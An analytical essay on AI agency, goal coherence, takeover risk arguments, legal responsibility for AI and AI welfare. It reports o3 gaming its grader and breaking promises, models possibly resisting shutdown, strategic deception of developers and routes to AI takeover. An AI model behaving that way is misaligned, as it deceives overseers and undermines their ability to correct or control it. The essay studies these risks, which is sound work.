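Dennett counts anything as an agent if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) treats successful prediction only as evidence that something really has the beliefs and goals that he and Pettit require of an agent.

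*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which together keep the house tidy. Its owner can predict that the toys will be back in their box by evening. But the robot never compares different ways of tidying, so the owner has no reason to expect it to invent a new one, such as getting rid of the children. Grace calls such a system a *weak pseudo-agent*. It reliably brings about a result in familiar conditions without looking for every possible way to achieve it.

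### From capability to a wrong goal

The usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI requires more than orderly behaviour. Grace sets it out in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because companies will pay for systems that pursue goals, training may produce them by accident, and inconsistent systems have reasons to become more consistent. Second, their goals will probably be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to give a system exactly the intended goal, and most goals are easier to achieve with resources that people also need. Third, such systems could take control of the future, suddenly or by gradually accumulating power.

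Sohl-Dickstein disputes the assumption that these systems will pursue their goals coherently. He expects incoherent systems to cause harms more like industrial accidents or misinformation than a takeover. He also thinks their faults would be easier to notice, because an incoherent system would misbehave throughout its development, whereas a coherent one with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicted with people's interests. This is reassuring only if the system isn't capable enough to hide a consistent goal by appearing incoherent.

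Hägele and colleagues also predict accidents, based on their error-incoherence results, but with an important exception. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They worry that the second kind will come to dominate as models become more capable. A model could then be consistently wrong because it had learned a faulty objective well. The later versions of o3, which sided more with the grader, may be an early example.

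In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also questioned the idea that an AI would focus on "a single, coherent, narrow goal", calling it a hidden assumption. He thinks models inherit many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology* replied that the idea is a carefully argued conclusion, and that a system with many goals may still behave as if it had one. The commenter argued that if the system's goals have diminishing returns, it will devote nearly all its resources to whichever goal takes longest to satisfy.

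For example, suppose a system makes a units of art and b units of bricks, and its utility is

(1 − e^(−a)) + (1 − e^(−b/100)).

Neither part can exceed 1, but the part for bricks approaches its limit much more slowly. With 1,000 units of material, the system would make about 14 units of art and 986 of bricks, so it would look obsessed with bricks.

But in the same example, the system would gain little from a takeover. Ten times as much material would raise its utility by only about 0.00005, out of a maximum of 2. It would risk losing everything for that only if the chance of failure were below about 1 in 38,000. A system whose utility had no upper limit might take a much bigger risk. Whether a system has one goal or several therefore matters less than how much it would still gain by taking more.

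### Influence and accidents

Accidents can also be very serious, even when nobody is pursuing a bad goal. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom.

Sohl-Dickstein's formula implies that incoherence doesn't necessarily make a system less effective, either. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 10 × 0.8 = 8, while a successor with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has 100 × 0.3 = 30. The successor would be less effective only if its coherent share fell below 8%.

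Critics of Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion say we should ask how much influence a system has, rather than how coherent it is. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though obviously more capable. Sohl-Dickstein has accepted part of this point, saying in a later Twitter discussion that losing control of a collection of incoherent systems seems worryingly plausible.

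The formula may exaggerate the danger from plans that fail if any step goes wrong. A system that takes the right step 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a 50-step plan only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Secretly seizing power might require such a plan, but crashing a payment system would not, since one bad step could be enough. Incoherence therefore offers some protection against long plans in which every step must succeed, but little against accidents.

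Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why more capable AIs are more dangerous: they are more likely to deceive their developers strategically, people will give them more work and freedom, and they will be better at gaining power. Greater freedom also makes accidents worse, because fewer people check each action.

The post guesses that, without specific precautions, AIs that tripled the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for full automation of the research. The post describes these numbers as very uncertain, and they don't measure how much of the risk depends on coherence.

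### How much goal-direction the argument needs

Grace puts goal-directed systems on a rough spectrum, with a thermostat near one end and, towards the other, a system that keeps a room at 68°F by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. No physical system can do enough computation to maximise utility perfectly. Whether the systems that companies build will be dangerous depends on how far along the spectrum they are.

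Companies have reasons to stop earlier. A system that maximises a slightly wrong goal will harm its owner's interests as well as other people's. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace still expects more goal-direction than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

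The pressure on inconsistent systems to reform themselves, which Grace argued for in 2021, may not make them fully coherent either. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears, but also prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but nobody knows how much rarer.

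A system's goals must also extend far enough into the future. Someone who only wants to win a timed game of chess has no reason to spend the game earning money for better lessons. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to finish today's report may have little to gain from years of secret planning.

Grace also points out that nearly the same argument applies to corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and can do things no individual can, and their goals don't match everyone else's. Yet most people don't expect corporations to destroy humanity. One reply is that people can't combine into a corporation that is vastly more intelligent than they are. Another is that corporations depend on employees, who can refuse orders. Either reply could be right, but both make the danger depend on intelligence or independence as well as on having a goal. Grace concludes that extinction from AI is a reasonable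 concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

### What developers select for

Grace suggested in 2022 that customers might mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, such as a description into a picture, without trying to change the world. Since then, companies have put great effort into agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that agents could already complete software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. Developers reward models for solving mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. The models learn to try another approach when one fails and to keep going until they succeed. Arbel and colleagues argue that this training makes models inclined to pursue objectives, not just able to.

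In reply to a similar point, one of the researchers behind the error-incoherence study said that companies are trying to reduce errors overall, not to change how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. That seems true, but fewer errors make long plans possible whether the errors come from bias or variance. If the system in the earlier example took the right step 99% of the time instead of 90%, it would complete 50 steps 61% of the time instead of 0.5%, and its error-incoherence could stay the same.

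Selecting for reliable work on long tasks therefore weakens Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance, because it favours models that stay internally coordinated over time and closely fit the assigned goal. It doesn't show that a model has a goal of its own when nobody has assigned one, and the finding that models' stated preferences hardly affected their effort is a reason to doubt that they do. To justify the fear that a model will pursue the wrong goal, a researcher would need to show that one unintended goal predicts what the model does in new situations, including when it has to find a new way to achieve that goal. High scores for choice consistency wouldn't show this.

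### Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm?

A person can be held responsible for harm caused by a machine whether or not the machine is coherent. If a heater catches fire, for example, a court can order the manufacturer to pay. But after the ferry disaster, nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. List calls this kind of shortfall a *responsibility gap*, and he argues that the ferry company itself should have been responsible. AI could create similar gaps if a system caused harm even though its developer, owner and operator had all been careful.

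List thinks an AI system could in principle be responsible on the same terms as a corporation. It would need to be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and respond to those judgements. It would also need enough information to judge and enough control to choose. A dog pursues goals but doesn't meet the first requirement. Many corporations do, according to List, because they have ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can also challenge their conduct and get reasons in reply.

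An agent needs internal coordination to act on its own judgements. If a firm's ethics committee bans a sales tactic and the sales team keeps using it, the firm has made a moral judgement but isn't acting on it. An AI system can fail in the same way, as the late version of o3 did when it broke its promises to satisfy the grader. Being able to explain why honesty matters therefore doesn't make a system fit to be responsible for a bank's accounts.

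List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be responsible or its legal representatives accept full responsibility, which might have to be backed by money or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability fills a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. An agreement about who pays doesn't by itself make the payer deserve blame.

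### Where the comparison with corporations fails

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that the comparison between corporations and AI systems fails because corporate decisions ultimately lead back to human agents and shareholders. List accepts that people make up a corporation but usually only cause an AI system to exist. He compares an AI's designers to parents, who shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. His comparison shows that an AI's actions needn't be its designers' actions. But a court can punish an adult child, and it has no equivalent way to punish an AI.

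Corporations also have charters and rules about who may act for them. If a warehouse worker signs a contract to buy another company, a court can check whether the worker had the authority. A developer can write a similar document for a model, but the model may not follow it. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI agent's goals as the combined result of its training data, several kinds of reward, instructions from the developer and user, and the situation it is in. These often conflict, and a model has no equivalent of a corporate board to resolve the conflicts.

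A corporation can own property, so a court can make it pay its victims. An AI system usually owns nothing, so its owner would have to pay any fine. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested exploring a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that such a status could create responsibility without anyone to punish, and notes that limited liability already encourages some companies to take excessive risks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system yet has legal personhood, and the most important feature of personhood is that others can enforce consequences when the person breaks the law.

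A penalty can deter an AI system only if it interferes with that system's goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for Betty's crimes and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either one prospers, Anna will confess to protect Betty, so a court has to punish both. Copies of a model could resemble either pair. Deleting one copy would not deter the others if they all shared a goal and could pursue it without that copy.

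The same uncertainty affects safety measures. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because models might otherwise try to avoid being shut down. As Arbel and colleagues point out, preserving the weights will not discourage this if the goals belong to a single conversation or a team of copies.

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the *A-corp*, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and go to court, and its actions would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. The AI managers would need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies that chose the wrong systems would waste their resources and close. They expect the surviving companies to be stable units with coherent goals, so that fines could deter them.

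Competition may not reliably make A-corps coherent. Ordinary firms have faced it for centuries, and Cyert and March still found unresolved conflicts between departments. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, partly because they could escape regulation. The proposal is also in tension with the argument about risk, because an A-corp would give AI systems resources and reward them for steadily pursuing shared goals, which is dangerous if the goals are bad. Arbel and colleagues reply that a system with something to lose is easier to influence. That is plausible while courts can still take its assets, but not if it becomes powerful enough to stop them.

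### Do stable preferences give a system interests?

On one common view of welfare, someone's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies their desires. Stable preferences matter because they show what would benefit someone. A friend knows what to offer a person who consistently chooses quiet evenings over parties, but if that person's choices contradict each other, satisfying one preference may frustrate another. On this view, an AI system with stable preferences across conversations would have a better claim to consideration than one whose preferences changed whenever someone reworded the question.

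But consistent choice can show what an entity's interests are only if it has any. List argues that an entity can't matter morally in its own right unless it is conscious or could become so, meaning that there is or could be something it is like to be it. A university may have the right to sign contracts because this helps people, even though the university itself feels nothing. List would allow AI systems similar rights if those rights served the interests of beings who do matter in themselves. Arbel and colleagues likewise separate legal incentives for AI from the question of whether AI is conscious.

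List says he wants a criterion that includes all humans and perhaps some animals, but excludes corporations and the AI systems of 2021. Choosing a criterion partly for its results weakens the support it gives them. But consciousness also has appeal apart from those results, since it is hard to see why frustrating a goal would matter if nobody felt anything or needed the outcome. His claim that AI lacks consciousness depends on a disputed scientific theory that links consciousness to highly integrated information processing of the kind found in mammals' brains. He accepts that future AI systems built more like brains might qualify.

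Choices can still be useful evidence of feeling when there are other reasons to suspect it. Suppose an injured hen gives up its favourite food to reach water containing a painkiller, and stops doing so once the injury heals. Pain would explain why it made that choice and why it stopped. A language model might describe the same trade-off accurately because it has read about injured animals. Its choices would be similar evidence only if imitating people didn't fully explain them.

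Choice consistency alone doesn't measure the strength of an entity's interests. If it did, a program that always divides its money equally would have stronger interests than the average Dutch adult. The roundworms, which passed their test as a group, would have stronger interests than people who make inconsistent choices because of frontal lobe damage, even though the damage doesn't make those people's pain matter any less.
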